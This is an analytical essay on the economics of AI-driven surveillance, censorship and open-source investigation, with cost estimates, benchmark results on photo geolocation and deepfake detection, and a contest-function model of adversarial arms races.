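Google's cheap models cost 30 cents per million input tokens in November 2026, according to the software company Fora Soft (2026). If each message takes 500 tokens, most of them for the instruction, reading 100 million messages a day costs $15,000, or about $5.5 million a year. An open model at 10 cents per million tokens would cut that to $1.8 million. Either would cost less than 2,000 reviewers, even at the lowest pay. A model ten times as expensive as Google's would cost $55 million a year to run on every message, but only about $550,000 on the 1% that the cheap model flags.

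China, a much larger case, had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023. If each sends 50 messages a day, reading them all at Google's price would cost about $2.9 billion a year. A Taiwanese research institute put China's spending on "stability maintenance", its term for public security, at $198.5 billion in 2019, so reading every message would add about 1.5%. Reviewing the flagged messages would be harder. If the same share of messages matters and the false-alarm rate is 1%, China would need about a million reviewers. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would reduce that to about 106,000.

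Video takes more computing. In 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that having AI read every security camera in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. Patel assumed 100 million cameras, one image every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per image and an open model at 10 cents per million tokens. That comes to 3.15 million images and $315 per camera each year. Google's models charge three times as much per token but use only 258 tokens per image, so reading the same images would cost $244 per camera and $24 billion in all, fairly close to Patel's estimate.

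The total is sensitive to the other assumptions. These sums cover only the model's input, and having it write a 30-token description of every image, at $2.50 per million tokens, would nearly double the bill. Sampling one image every ten seconds can miss a punch or a theft, while sampling one per second costs ten times as much. But nothing happens in front of most cameras for most of the night, and if a simple motion detector discards nine images in ten, the cost falls to about $24 per camera.

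For comparison, round-the-clock monitoring by guards who earn $20 an hour and watch 20 screens each costs $8,760 a year per camera. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union writes in an essay that nobody wants to pay for officers to stand watch on every block.

Cameras now cost more than the AI that reads their images. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology is spending over $3 million on more than 500 AI cameras, according to a student newspaper report quoted in Schneier's *MIT to Become Hotbed of AI Video Surveillance* (2026). That is about $6,000 per camera, including wiring, which would pay for Google's model to read one camera's images for almost 25 years. Patel's figure also leaves out the difficulty of getting the images, since shops and households own many of the cameras.

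The Next Web's *Why video is the first frontier* reports that the American startup Lumana already handles more than a billion images a day from over 50,000 cameras, or roughly one image per camera every four seconds. At Google's price, processing these images would cost $28 million a year. That is a lot for a company that has raised $64 million in total, so Lumana presumably uses smaller, specialised models for most of the work.

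If the price falls 1.7-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the lowest level of performance, the $24 billion would still be almost $3 billion after four years. If it falls tenfold a year, it would be $2.4 million, which a mid-sized city could afford. The slower rate may be the better guide, because describing a street scene requires performance closer to that lowest level.

### Why China still employs censors

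Most well-documented monitoring of text is in China, where platforms are responsible for policing their users. Ryan and colleagues found that AI does much of this policing. Baidu sells a system that sorts posts into high-risk and standard queues and leaves satire and coded language to people. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, sells a similar service to smaller companies, and one of its products can check messages in workplace chat groups. More than 3,000 recruitment firms supply human censors. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), private firms have become integral to the government's control of information.

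Censorship has therefore become almost a commodity within China. Firms buy it because the law requires them to, but they gain no say over what people may discuss, because the Communist Party still decides what they have to remove.

*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment by the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law, gives one reason why AI hasn't replaced the human censors. Law argues that repression deprives the software of examples, because people who fear punishment censor themselves or invent coded phrases that it hasn't seen. Job advertisements support part of this, since employers ask for "political acumen" and expect reviewers to report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them.

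Law's argument is probably stronger for older software, which had to learn from examples, than for models that follow instructions. But even a very capable model needs up-to-date information about what the party objects to. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and whether people might live to 150. Jokes about immortality then became sensitive. One WeChat user reported that a message with such a joke vanished from their phone and never reached their colleague.

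No model could have predicted before the parade that this topic would matter. Somebody had to notice and decide, but a few people can do that for the whole country if software carries out their decision everywhere. So even if censorship needs human judgement, China may not always need as many censors as it has now. Ryan and colleagues expect better technology to reduce the number, while Law points out that nobody knows whether AI has lowered the total cost of stability maintenance so far.

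Speaking a language with few speakers used to give people some protection from monitoring. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few for companies to build good models for their languages without state support, and in 2025 commercial models such as DeepSeek handled those languages badly. The government has paid for the work instead, and a state laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated aim of monitoring public opinion. Police can also translate messages with a model such as Tencent's Hy-MT3 and screen them in Chinese.

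The Minzu laboratory also wants to monitor public opinion in countries along the Belt and Road, China's programme of foreign investment and infrastructure. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey. Ryan and colleagues cite the laboratory's own publications as evidence of this aim, but they don't show that it has a working system abroad.

### What American police can search

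In the United States, the clearest change is that police can more easily combine what they already record. A real-time crime centre is a room where officers watch feeds from across a city. About 300 cities have one, according to Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor interviewed by the Center for Humane Technology (2026). NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026) describes Fusus, software from the police supplier Axon that brings together street cameras, body cameras, emergency calls, gunshot detectors and the cameras of participating businesses. Just over 100 agencies used Fusus in 2024, and Axon says the number has more than doubled since.

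Small police forces can afford Fusus, which costs $25,000 to $100,000 a year according to documents obtained by the news site 404 Media. The documents also show Fusus staff helping police in Starkville, a college town in Mississippi, plan cameras at student apartment buildings. New Orleans spent $5 million on a monitoring centre in 2017, according to EFF's *Surveillance Camera Networks*, though the two costs aren't directly comparable.

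Much of the benefit comes from connecting systems, as it did for L'Oréal's customer service advisers. A police captain in Oklahoma City told NPR that without connected systems, analysts could still use 40 separate ones, but more slowly. In Greenville County, South Carolina, officers combined city footage with number plate records to find a man who had shot a policeman, and neither this nor the Oklahoma City analysts' work needs a frontier model.

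AI lets users search footage by description. MIT's cameras should be able to classify people by clothing colour, gender and age from up to 35 feet away, and newer systems can answer plain questions about a video. Suppose police want to find a man in a red coat who passed one of 200 cameras during a particular hour. One image per camera every ten seconds makes 72,000 images, which Google's model can process for about $6. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag 72 images, which an officer can check in a few minutes.

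Police tracing a person after an event can tolerate the same error rate that would require 200 reviewers for a country's messages, because they know what they are looking for and roughly where and when. Cheap AI is therefore much closer to adequate for this task than for picking out future criminals or dissidents from a whole population. Even this use gives police a lot of power over anyone they already have a reason to look for, such as people who attended a particular protest.

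### Who gets this power

The best evidence on whether such tools help rulers keep control comes from facial recognition in the 2010s. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of unrest across China with government purchases of the technology, using six years of municipal procurement records, according to IEEE Spectrum's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*. Where unrest broke out, local governments then bought more facial recognition, and those purchases reduced later unrest. The buyers included city police forces, according to MIT News, so the central government wasn't the only one with this capability.

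The software these cities bought was much weaker than today's, which suggests that facial recognition became adequate for this purpose years ago. But cities that bought it after a protest may also have sent more police onto the streets, and the software would not have reduced unrest without the cities' existing power to detain the people it identified.

A later study followed the technology abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected 1,636 sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China made 250 of the sales and the United States 215. The averages per importing country look like this:

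| Seller | Strong democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 deals | 8.5 deals |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Beraja and colleagues say that weak democracies and autocracies are more likely to import surveillance AI, relative to their imports of other advanced technology such as robots. Strong democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI in total. Weak democracies and autocracies also bought more from China in years of unrest, with no sign of a rise beforehand, and the purchases coincided with a wider decline in their political institutions. Strong democracies showed no such pattern.

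A ruler who has decided on a crackdown might buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time, so the timing doesn't prove that the cameras caused the decline. The data also count announced deals rather than use, so a Huawei "safe city" project in Laos and the security system that the German company Bosch supplied for a bridge in southern China each count as one deal. The study ends before language models could read messages or describe video cheaply.

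These sales are good evidence that surveillance tools spread to weaker states. A government that could never have developed facial recognition can buy it, and can now use open models to add text and video analysis cheaply. The benefit to small police forces is even clearer. Starkville already had officers and legal authority, but it could never have paid people to watch every camera in town.

The other resources don't get cheaper as fast as AI does. At MIT's price, 10,000 cameras for a capital city would cost $60 million, while having a model read the footage would cost about $2.4 million a year. China can make Tencent screen WeChat, but a small state whose citizens use encrypted apps run by foreign companies can't read their messages, however good its model is. A state also needs trained people. Law cites leaked material on the internet monitoring systems that China exports, in which AI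 flags suspicious users but human analysts review the alerts and decide what to do.

Data on a population has more limited uses for a government that can't police it. Files leaked from the Chinese company GoLaxy contain about 23 million household registration records from Taiwan, roughly one for every resident, along with profiles of 24,000 civic organisations. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) names a psychological warfare unit of the Chinese army among GoLaxy's clients. GoLaxy's clients can use the records to decide whom to target with propaganda, but they can't send police to people's homes in Taiwan.

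Cheap monitoring therefore seems to spread mainly among organisations that already hold data and some authority over people, including many small ones that used to lack the staff for it. An outsider can use the same models on public posts and satellite images, but not on a city's cameras. The government's ability to use an old power on everybody matters more to people under surveillance than any new power it has gained. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice told NPR that police once had to follow someone or sit outside a house, which took time and staff. Because of this, police left most people unwatched, even where the law didn't protect them.

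## What do journalists, campaigners and small states gain from the same tools?

An outsider can't search a city's cameras, but a lot of evidence about wars, ships and companies is public or for sale. *Open-source intelligence* means drawing conclusions from such material, including social media posts, satellite images, the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, company registers and leaked files. Newsrooms, campaigners and governments without spy satellites depend on it, and like the police they have more material than their staff can look through. CEOBS, a British charity that tracks environmental damage from wars, has relied on a few researchers to go through satellite images by hand. It calls this effective but hard to scale, and now asks volunteers to help find damage in Iran and Lebanon.

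### Counting the damage at American bases

CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) describes how Washington Post reporters found out how much damage Iran had done to American bases in the region during its 2026 war with the United States and Israel. It doesn't mention AI, but the reporters' steps show where AI could save work.

Iran published satellite images of more than a hundred strikes that it called successful. Cheap AI can save a lot of time collecting and reading such material. It can search thousands of posts, transcribe what people say in videos and translate Persian captions well enough to show which ones matter. A person then has to recheck only the items the story will rely on.

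The reporters then had to check whether the images were genuine, since Iran had obvious reasons to exaggerate. They laid them over the latest sharp images they could get from Planet Labs, an American company whose satellites photograph most of the world's land daily, and over blurrier ones from the European programme Copernicus. Software can line up images and mark what has changed, but a person still has to decide whether a dark patch is a burnt roof or a shadow, and whether Iran could have edited it in.

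The reporters also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's images didn't show. Their final count was 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, scores more than anyone had publicly acknowledged.

AI can save even more work when a story starts with a leak. One of Google's cheap models can sort a million documents of 2,000 tokens each for $600. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, a reporter who skims 500 a day would need 20 days to get through the false alarms, compared with eight working years to skim the whole leak.

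### Where was this photograph taken?

Locating a photograph takes unusual knowledge. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu worked out where a picture of a road was taken. Casapu is a world champion at GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of Google Street View images. A white house with a red roof suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, which narrowed the location to northern Portugal or Galicia, and the flat, wide signposts were Spanish.

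Few newsrooms employ anyone like Casapu. In *GeoAgent* (2026), six volunteers with some experience of the game had average errors of between 1,720 and 3,751 km. The paper concludes that leading models do better than non-experts. The least skilled people probably gain the most from these tools, as they do in customer support.

Bellingcat, a research group known for open-source investigations, has tested whether chatbots can work out where its own holiday photos were taken. In June 2025 it gave 25 photos to 20 models. A few ChatGPT models narrowly beat Google Lens, an image search tool that investigators already used, and the rest did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes how Bellingcat repeated the test two months later with 20 of the photos and 24 models. Google's AI Mode, a feature of its search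 engine, came first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the older OpenAI model that had won in June, and even GPT-5 Pro, at €200 a month, did no better than the older model on the five hardest photos. Most of the models invented something at some point.

A larger test from November 2026 shows how far cheap models trail. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, gave 23 models 42 locations from GeoGuessr championship finals. The models could turn, zoom and walk along the street before answering. A guess that is *d* kilometres off scores

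*5,000 × e^(−d ÷ 1,492)*

so a guess 1,000 km away gets about 2,560 points.

| Player | Average score | Equivalent to missing by |
|---|---|---|
| Human finalists (better of two guesses) | 4,770 | 70 km |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 207 km |
| Qwen3.7-Plus (cheaper) | 3,964 | 346 km |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 2,016 | 1,355 km |
| Qwen3.5-35B (small) | 252 | 4,454 km |

The lowest scores understate the weaker models' ability. Across all 23 models, 46% of the championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or answered "I don't know". On a second set of locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on the ones it answered. It may have skipped the hard ones, which is fine for an investigator. An "I don't know" scores zero in the game, but it does a newsroom much less harm than a confident mistake.

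Open models nearly matched a closed model at locating single photographs in one study, but fell well behind in two others. *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen-3-VL-30B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a top-end gaming card, placed 36% of one set of photos within 25 km, against 38% for GPT-5.2. In Talreja, Diao and colleagues' *GeoRC* (2026), small open models named the right country 58 to 69% of the time, against 91% for the best closed model. In *Where on Earth?* (2025), the best closed model scored 56% and the best open one 35%.

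Precision is a problem for journalists, campaigners and small states alike. In the test by Mao and colleagues, the five models that were best at naming places got the country right 82 to 89% of the time but the street only 27 to 46% of the time. An investigator who needs to show that a missile hit a particular building still has to match the photograph to a satellite image. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, has compared AI to an electric whisk (quoted in Willison, 2025). It does the same job faster, but the investigator still has to check the result.

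### Finding ships that don't broadcast

Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit organisation in Washington, has used AI to find ships that are not publicly tracked, which no newsroom could have done by hand. Many ships broadcast their position for safety, but not all have to, and crews who fish illegally often switch the signal off. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) looked for ships in free images from the European satellite Sentinel-1, whose radar works through cloud and darkness. One neural network detected objects on the water and estimated their length, and another classified vessels as fishing or non-fishing. The researchers then compared the results with 53 billion broadcast positions and counted any ship without a match as not publicly tracked.

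They found that 72 to 76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking. The radar showed fairly similar amounts of fishing in the European and African waters of the Mediterranean, whereas broadcasts alone had suggested more than ten times as much in the European waters. It also showed an average of more than five untracked fishing vessels a week in the Galápagos Marine Reserve.

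The networks were good enough for this, even though they missed up to 30% of vessels 25 metres long, because a map of where fleets gather doesn't need to include every boat. Better images also seem to have helped more than a better model could, because the radar can't pick up most boats under 15 metres, whatever software is used. Adding ordinary photographs from another free satellite roughly tripled the organisation's detection capacity, according to Global Fishing Watch's *In landmark year for ocean transparency*.

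This can help a small state protect its own waters. Gabon, with about 2.5 million people, has begun working with Global Fishing Watch to monitor its seas through shared data. It is too early to judge results. But Gabon can fine a ship or refuse it a licence, which a campaign group can't do, and it no longer has to pay for basic satellite monitoring. Global Fishing Watch says it helped with more than 400 actions against vessels worldwide in 2025.

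The data are more useful for planning patrols than for chasing individual vessels. In the years Paolo and colleagues studied, the radar satellites passed over most coasts about once every six days, so a trawler could be gone before a patrol boat arrived. Gabon can use the data to learn which waters to patrol and in which months, but it still needs boats to patrol them.

### Mapping destroyed buildings without AI

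Some of the most useful tools are simpler still. Bellingcat's *When Satellite Imagery Goes Dark* introduces a free map of likely damage in Iran and the Gulf, built by Ollie Ballinger of University College London. The map uses the same radar satellite and an ordinary statistical test. For each point on the ground, the software takes a year of radar echoes from before the war and finds the range that contains 99% of them. If the echoes since the war began keep falling outside that range, something there has probably changed. Because the software compares each place only with its own past, it avoids a common failure of AI models, which may work in the cities they were trained on but fail elsewhere.

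Ballinger tested the method on more than two million buildings in 30 cities that the United Nations had already checked for damage. Given a random damaged building and a random intact one, it rates the damaged one as more likely to be damaged about 87% of the time. This performance rivals that of AI systems that use expensive high-resolution images. Another research group, Conflict Ecology, had used Sentinel-1 to assess building damage across all of Iran and Lebanon by mid-April, as its *Building Damage Assessment Portal* (2026) shows.

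But a score of 87% is far too low to support an accusation. A test with that score might catch four fifths of damaged buildings and wrongly flag a fifth of intact ones. In a city with 1,000 damaged buildings out of 100,000, it would flag 800 damaged buildings and almost 20,000 intact ones. A stricter setting would raise fewer false alarms but miss more damage. Investigators therefore look for clusters, especially around likely targets such as barracks, and then check each cluster.

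Bellingcat gives an example from Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar used by American forces. The map suggested damage to a warehouse. An ordinary satellite photograph showed a large black patch on the building's white roof, and Qatar's defence ministry had said that an Iranian missile struck the base in early March. Each piece of evidence was weak on its own, but the three came from different sources and were consistent.

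### Why publishing takes more certainty than finding leads

A newsroom can use the same model for leads and for published claims, but the adequacy threshold is very different. Suppose that checking a lead costs $100 and that a true story is worth $5,000 to a newsroom. A lead is then worth checking if it has more than a 2% chance of being right. Now suppose that a false story would cost the newsroom $95,000 in corrections, legal fees and lost readers. If *p* is the chance that the story is true, publishing pays only if

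*p × $5,000 > (1 − p) × $95,000*

which means that *p* must be above 95%. A chatbot that locates one photo in three correctly is very useful for leads and nowhere near adequate for publication.

The police can follow weak leads too, and a court may demand strong proof before it convicts anyone. But if officers search the wrong house, the people who live there suffer most of the harm, and the police keep their powers. A newsroom or campaign group has influence only as long as people believe it, so one bad mistake gives everyone it has accused a reason to dismiss the rest of its work.

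Models are also bad at showing why they are right. Talreja and colleagues had GeoGuessr experts, including Casapu, write down the clues they used for 500 scenes, then scored other explanations out of 100 by how well they matched the experts' clues. The experts scored about 57 against each other, and the best model scored 44. A language model given the location but not the picture scored 18. Small open-weight models scored between 22 and 29, only slightly better than the model without the picture.

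Georgia Tech reports that James Hays, one of the researchers, thinks the models recognise a place first and then look for evidence, some of which they fabricate. An editor can't print the result just because the model is usually right, since readers can only check evidence, such as a signpost, that is actually in the picture.

The strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 shows how much can depend on evidence that outsiders can check. It killed about 175 people, most of them children. According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), newsrooms used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school, and used videos to identify the weapon as probably an American Tomahawk missile. President Trump denied American involvement, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said open sources were not the place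 to determine what had happened. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible. If the newsrooms had named the wrong missile, the denial would have been much easier to believe.

### Losing access to the evidence

A week after the Minab strike, Planet Labs began delaying its images of the Gulf, at first by four days and soon by fourteen. Shakil (2026) reports that on 4 April the company said it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, because the American government had asked all satellite companies to do so. The stated aim was to stop Iran from using the images to choose targets. Sam Lair, a researcher on weapons proliferation, told CJR that a two-week delay would have been enough for that, and suspected that the real reason was embarrassment.

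Planet restored its Middle East images in July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in November the New York Times found that the Trump administration was again pressing companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones, as Abdel-Ghani (2026) reports in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*. By early December companies were again restricting pictures of the region, and American officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using them to target American bases, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026).

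American law lets the government order satellite companies to withhold images for national security, but the government has never formally used that power. Companies have withheld images when asked, perhaps because they also sell to the military. The defence and intelligence business of Planet, one of these companies, grew by more than 50% in a year.

States can lose access too, even during a war, if another government controls it. In March 2025, after President Trump paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, an American agency suspended Ukrainian accounts on the system through which it shares commercial satellite images, Seyler (2025) reports. Ukraine could reportedly still use images it had bought itself, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2025). The suspension lasted less than a week and had ended by 12 March, as Коваленко (2025) reports in *Maxar відновила доступ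 до супутникових знімків для України*.

Investigators have got around the restrictions by buying images from Airbus in France for a few hundred dollars each, using free ones from Copernicus or, like the Washington Post, testing what Iran released. A researcher at NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, reused the method behind Bellingcat's map, also to get around the restrictions. The researcher had trained only in political science, which shows how easy the method is to use. But the researcher warned that knowing where to look takes expertise in the region.

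These substitutes are slower or less sharp. Bellingcat's map gets new data once or twice a week and doesn't show drone damage to the side of a tower block. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still disagree about what happened.

Other sources can close just as suddenly. In August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Governments can restrict ship signals received on their coasts. Fabricated images make the remaining sources harder to trust. Journalists can also lose access to the AI itself, as when OpenAI withdrew o4-mini-high soon after it had won Bellingcat's test. An open-weight model would have stayed available, which may matter more to a small newsroom than a few points of accuracy.

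Better AI also doesn't give outside investigators the power to demand information. Police can get a warrant for a phone, and a tax office can demand a company's accounts, but a reporter can only ask. When CJR asked eight American government offices about the missing images, three didn't reply and five declined to comment. Governments sometimes give outsiders some authority, as Chile did when it authorised citizens to help monitor the protected waters around the Juan Fernández Islands. Without such authority, investigators have to persuade a court, a parliament or the public to act on what they find. Emily Tripp, who runs the conflict monitoring group Airwars, worries that those with the power to act increasingly believe such findings only if they come with expensive satellite images.

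## What happens when opponents use AI too?

When an opponent can adapt, how good an AI tool must be to be adequate depends on what the opponent does. Once newsrooms can recognise one kind of fake image, the people making the fakes can switch to another. If they do, the newsrooms' software is no longer adequate, even though it works exactly as before. A satellite image, by contrast, doesn't change when an investigator finds a better way to read it.

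### A formula for contests

Economists often model a contest between two sides of quality *a* and *b* with this formula:

*chance that A wins = a^r ÷ (a^r + b^r)*

The exponent *r* measures how much quality matters compared with luck. Suppose A's quality is 100 and B's is 95:

| r | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 20 | 74% |
| 100 | 99% |

*Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) reviews several ways to derive the formula. In one, each side's performance is its quality multiplied by random luck, and the better performance wins. The less luck varies, the higher *r* is. London's trading races have a very high *r* because whoever arrives first gets the trade, however small the lead.

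To keep the same chance of winning, A has to stay ahead of B by the same proportion. Winning three times in four requires three times B's quality if *r* is 1, but only 5.6% more than B's quality if *r* is 20. In both cases, if B improves by 30%, A has to improve by 30% too.

A researcher with the results of many contests can estimate *r* by plotting the logarithm of A's odds of winning against the logarithm of the quality ratio and taking the slope. This works because A's odds are (*a* ÷ *b*)^*r*, so their logarithm is *r* times the logarithm of the ratio. For example, if a side that is 10% better wins 60% of the time, *r* is ln 1.5 ÷ ln 1.1, or about 4.3.

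Quality is hard to observe in real contests, so researchers use substitutes. Hwang estimated contest formulas from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. Jia and colleagues note that Hwang measured strength by troop numbers, which leaves out morale and supplies. The state of a contest can also change how hard each side tries. A basketball team that is far ahead rests its best players, so Jia left out games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters.

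The value of *r* also depends on the unit used to measure quality, so whether a "small" gap decides a contest depends partly on that unit. A 5% lead on a test where *r* is 20 gives the same odds as having 2.8 times the computing power when *r* for computing power is 1.

### Evidence from board games

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how computing turns into wins at Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models that learned by playing against themselves, then had them play each other, with 1,024 matches per pairing. A model with twice its opponent's training computing won about two thirds of the time, which means that *r* is about 1. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, calculate an *r* of about 1.3 from Jones's results, and found 0.55 in their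 own experiments with Connect Four and a game called Pentago. The formula then gives these chances of winning:

| Game | With 5% more computing | With twice as much | With ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago (r = 0.55) | 51% | 59% | 78% |
| Hex, Jones's rule of thumb (r = 1) | 51% | 67% | 91% |
| Hex, as recalculated (r = 1.3) | 52% | 71% | 95% |

A 5% lead in computing hardly matters in a single game but matters a great deal over many. If *r* is 1 and results are independent, the side with 5% more computing has about a 99% chance of winning more than half of 10,000 games. This is why a tiny edge in prediction is so valuable to a trading firm, which makes many trades.

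Jones offers a possible explanation for the two-thirds rule. If each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins, a player with twice its opponent's computing wins two thirds of the time. Playing Hex might similarly be a search for the best strategy in a pool, although Jones says the matching figure could be a coincidence. Other contests that involve searching, such as looking for the most convincing argument, might work the same way.

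In such a contest, a follower would keep losing at the same rate for as long as it lagged the leader by the same amount of time. In *Meek Models*, the leader's effective computing grows 14-fold a year from hardware, methods and spending combined. The leader would therefore have 2.4 times as much as a follower four months behind, and with an *r* of 1, that follower would win about 29% of the time. A follower a year behind would win 7% of the time.

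The follower can make up some of the difference by running its model for longer on each problem. In Hex, a model trained with a tenth as much computing could play equally well with about 15 times as much computing during the game. A small law firm could perhaps afford that for one important case, but the operator of a spam filter couldn't afford it for every message.

The advantage shrinks near perfect play. The largest Connect Four models came within 10 rating points of a perfect player, who would be expected to score only 51.4% against them, so further training could add almost nothing. Gundlach and colleagues mention this as a limit on their exception for contests. On the largest Hex board Jones used, nine cells by nine, a program could reach perfect play in under three hours on a single gaming graphics card. But adding a row and a column multiplied the computing needed by seven, and most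 contests outside games have no fixed set of moves. A lawyer can raise a new argument and a forger can try a new kind of fake, so a performance ceiling is much harder to reach.

### Fake media against detectors

Detectors of AI-made images, video and sound used to score almost perfectly on standard tests. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested them on material that people had actually come across in 2024. Most of it came from social media or users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking service popular with journalists. It included 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages.

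The table shows how often a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so 50% is no better than guessing. The open detectors in it are the ones that did best after the researchers retrained them on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest.

| Material | Open detector on its original tests | On 2024 material | After retraining | Best commercial detector |
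|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 96% | 63% | 82% | 79% |
| Audio | 100% | 58% | 92% | 93% |
| Images | 98% | 53% | 73% | 90% |

The test was harder than everyday use, because people tend to submit things they can't judge for themselves. The audio scores may overstate the accuracy of commercial detectors, since the researchers relied partly on such detectors to label the recordings. Even so, no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy, the researchers' low estimate for trained human analysts. Retraining brought free video and audio detectors roughly level with the commercial ones. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the companies' advantage may come mainly from how they choose their training data, so a newsroom may need recent examples of fakes more than a more sophisticated detector.

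Detectors that aren't trained on new examples miss more of the newer fakes. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) tested six systems on about 21,700 images posted on X between 2023 and 2025, half of them AI-generated. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of the fakes from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. The detection rate of Gemma 3, a general-purpose open model, fell from 82% to 62%. The rate of false alarms on genuine photographs stayed fairly stable.

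The people who posted these images may not have been trying to fool a detector. Companies that make image generators want realistic pictures for their customers, and that realism alone may be enough to make old detectors fail. An opponent who deliberately tried to evade detectors would probably make them fail more often.

*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) examined fakes from 21 generators released between 2016 and 2024. How far a detector's stated confidence could be trusted depended on how well the detector handled each generator. After accounting for this, the generator's release date had no clear effect. This is encouraging for anyone who can keep updating a detector, though 21 generators are too few to rule out a modest effect of release date.

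*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) describes a system designed to be updated frequently. It runs a competition that rewards some participants for producing fakes and others for detecting them, and new generators can enter within hours. Later versions did better on generators that were new to the first version, improving from 84% to 90% for images and from 86% to 94% for video on the measure used in the table above.

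Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells the detector, but they also report a much less flattering result. On the 2024 videos, the detector caught 24% of the fakes when set to wrongly flag only 1% of genuine videos. If a platform received a million videos a day and 1% were fake, the detector would catch 2,400 of the 10,000 fakes and wrongly flag 9,900 genuine videos. The April 2026 detector was also tested on fakes that were about two years old, so today's fakes may be harder to catch.

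Many deceivers don't need AI. Of the misleading image posts that Chrysidis and colleagues collected from X's user-written fact-checks, 60% used a genuine picture with a false caption and 16% used an AI-generated picture. A perfect AI-image detector would correctly classify the genuine pictures as authentic, but someone would still have to find out where and when they were taken.

### Spam, fraud and filters that age

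Filters against spam and fraud also become less effective over time. *DRIFT* (2026) measured this for a related kind of filter, which recognises web addresses that malicious software generates automatically. The researchers trained three existing filters on data from a given year and tested them on later years, up to 2025. The share of malicious addresses that the filters missed rose sharply over time. Filters trained on 2023 data made fairly few errors at first but got much worse within a year or two, so an organisation that retrains its filter only once can't expect it to stay adequate.

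Cheap AI can help the sender even if it doesn't make messages more convincing. Suppose fraudulent messages cost a cent each to write and send, and a filter stops 99% of them. Each message that gets through then costs the fraudster $1. If one delivered message in 1,000 earns $5,000, each is worth $5 on average and the fraud is profitable. A better filter that stops 99.9% raises the cost per delivered message to $10, which makes the fraud unprofitable. But if AI then cuts the cost of writing and sending a message to a tenth of a cent, the cost per delivered message falls back to $1. The filter then needs another large improvement to make the fraud unprofitable again.

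In a contest, a better model can be worth buying even if its owner ends up no safer than before. Without the improved filter, each delivered message would cost the fraudster only 10 cents, and many more kinds of fraud would be profitable.

### When everyone can write a good cover letter

Job applicants compete for an employer's attention, and a well-written letter used to help partly because it took work. The economist Michael Spence described this kind of signal in 1973. An employer can learn something from it if able workers find it easier to produce than others do. For example, a programmer who understands a job can explain in a few minutes how to do it, while one who doesn't may need an hour and still write something vague.

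Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short contracts. They used a language model to rate how closely each application fitted the job description. Before language models were widely used, an application better tailored than roughly five in six others had the same advantage over an average one as a bid $26 lower, which was a lot when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Well-tailored applications were also a sign of effort, and workers who made an effort were more likely to finish the job.

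After language models spread, employers were willing to pay much less for a tailored application, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. When workers wrote applications with the site's own AI tool, they tended to have spent less effort on the better-tailored ones.

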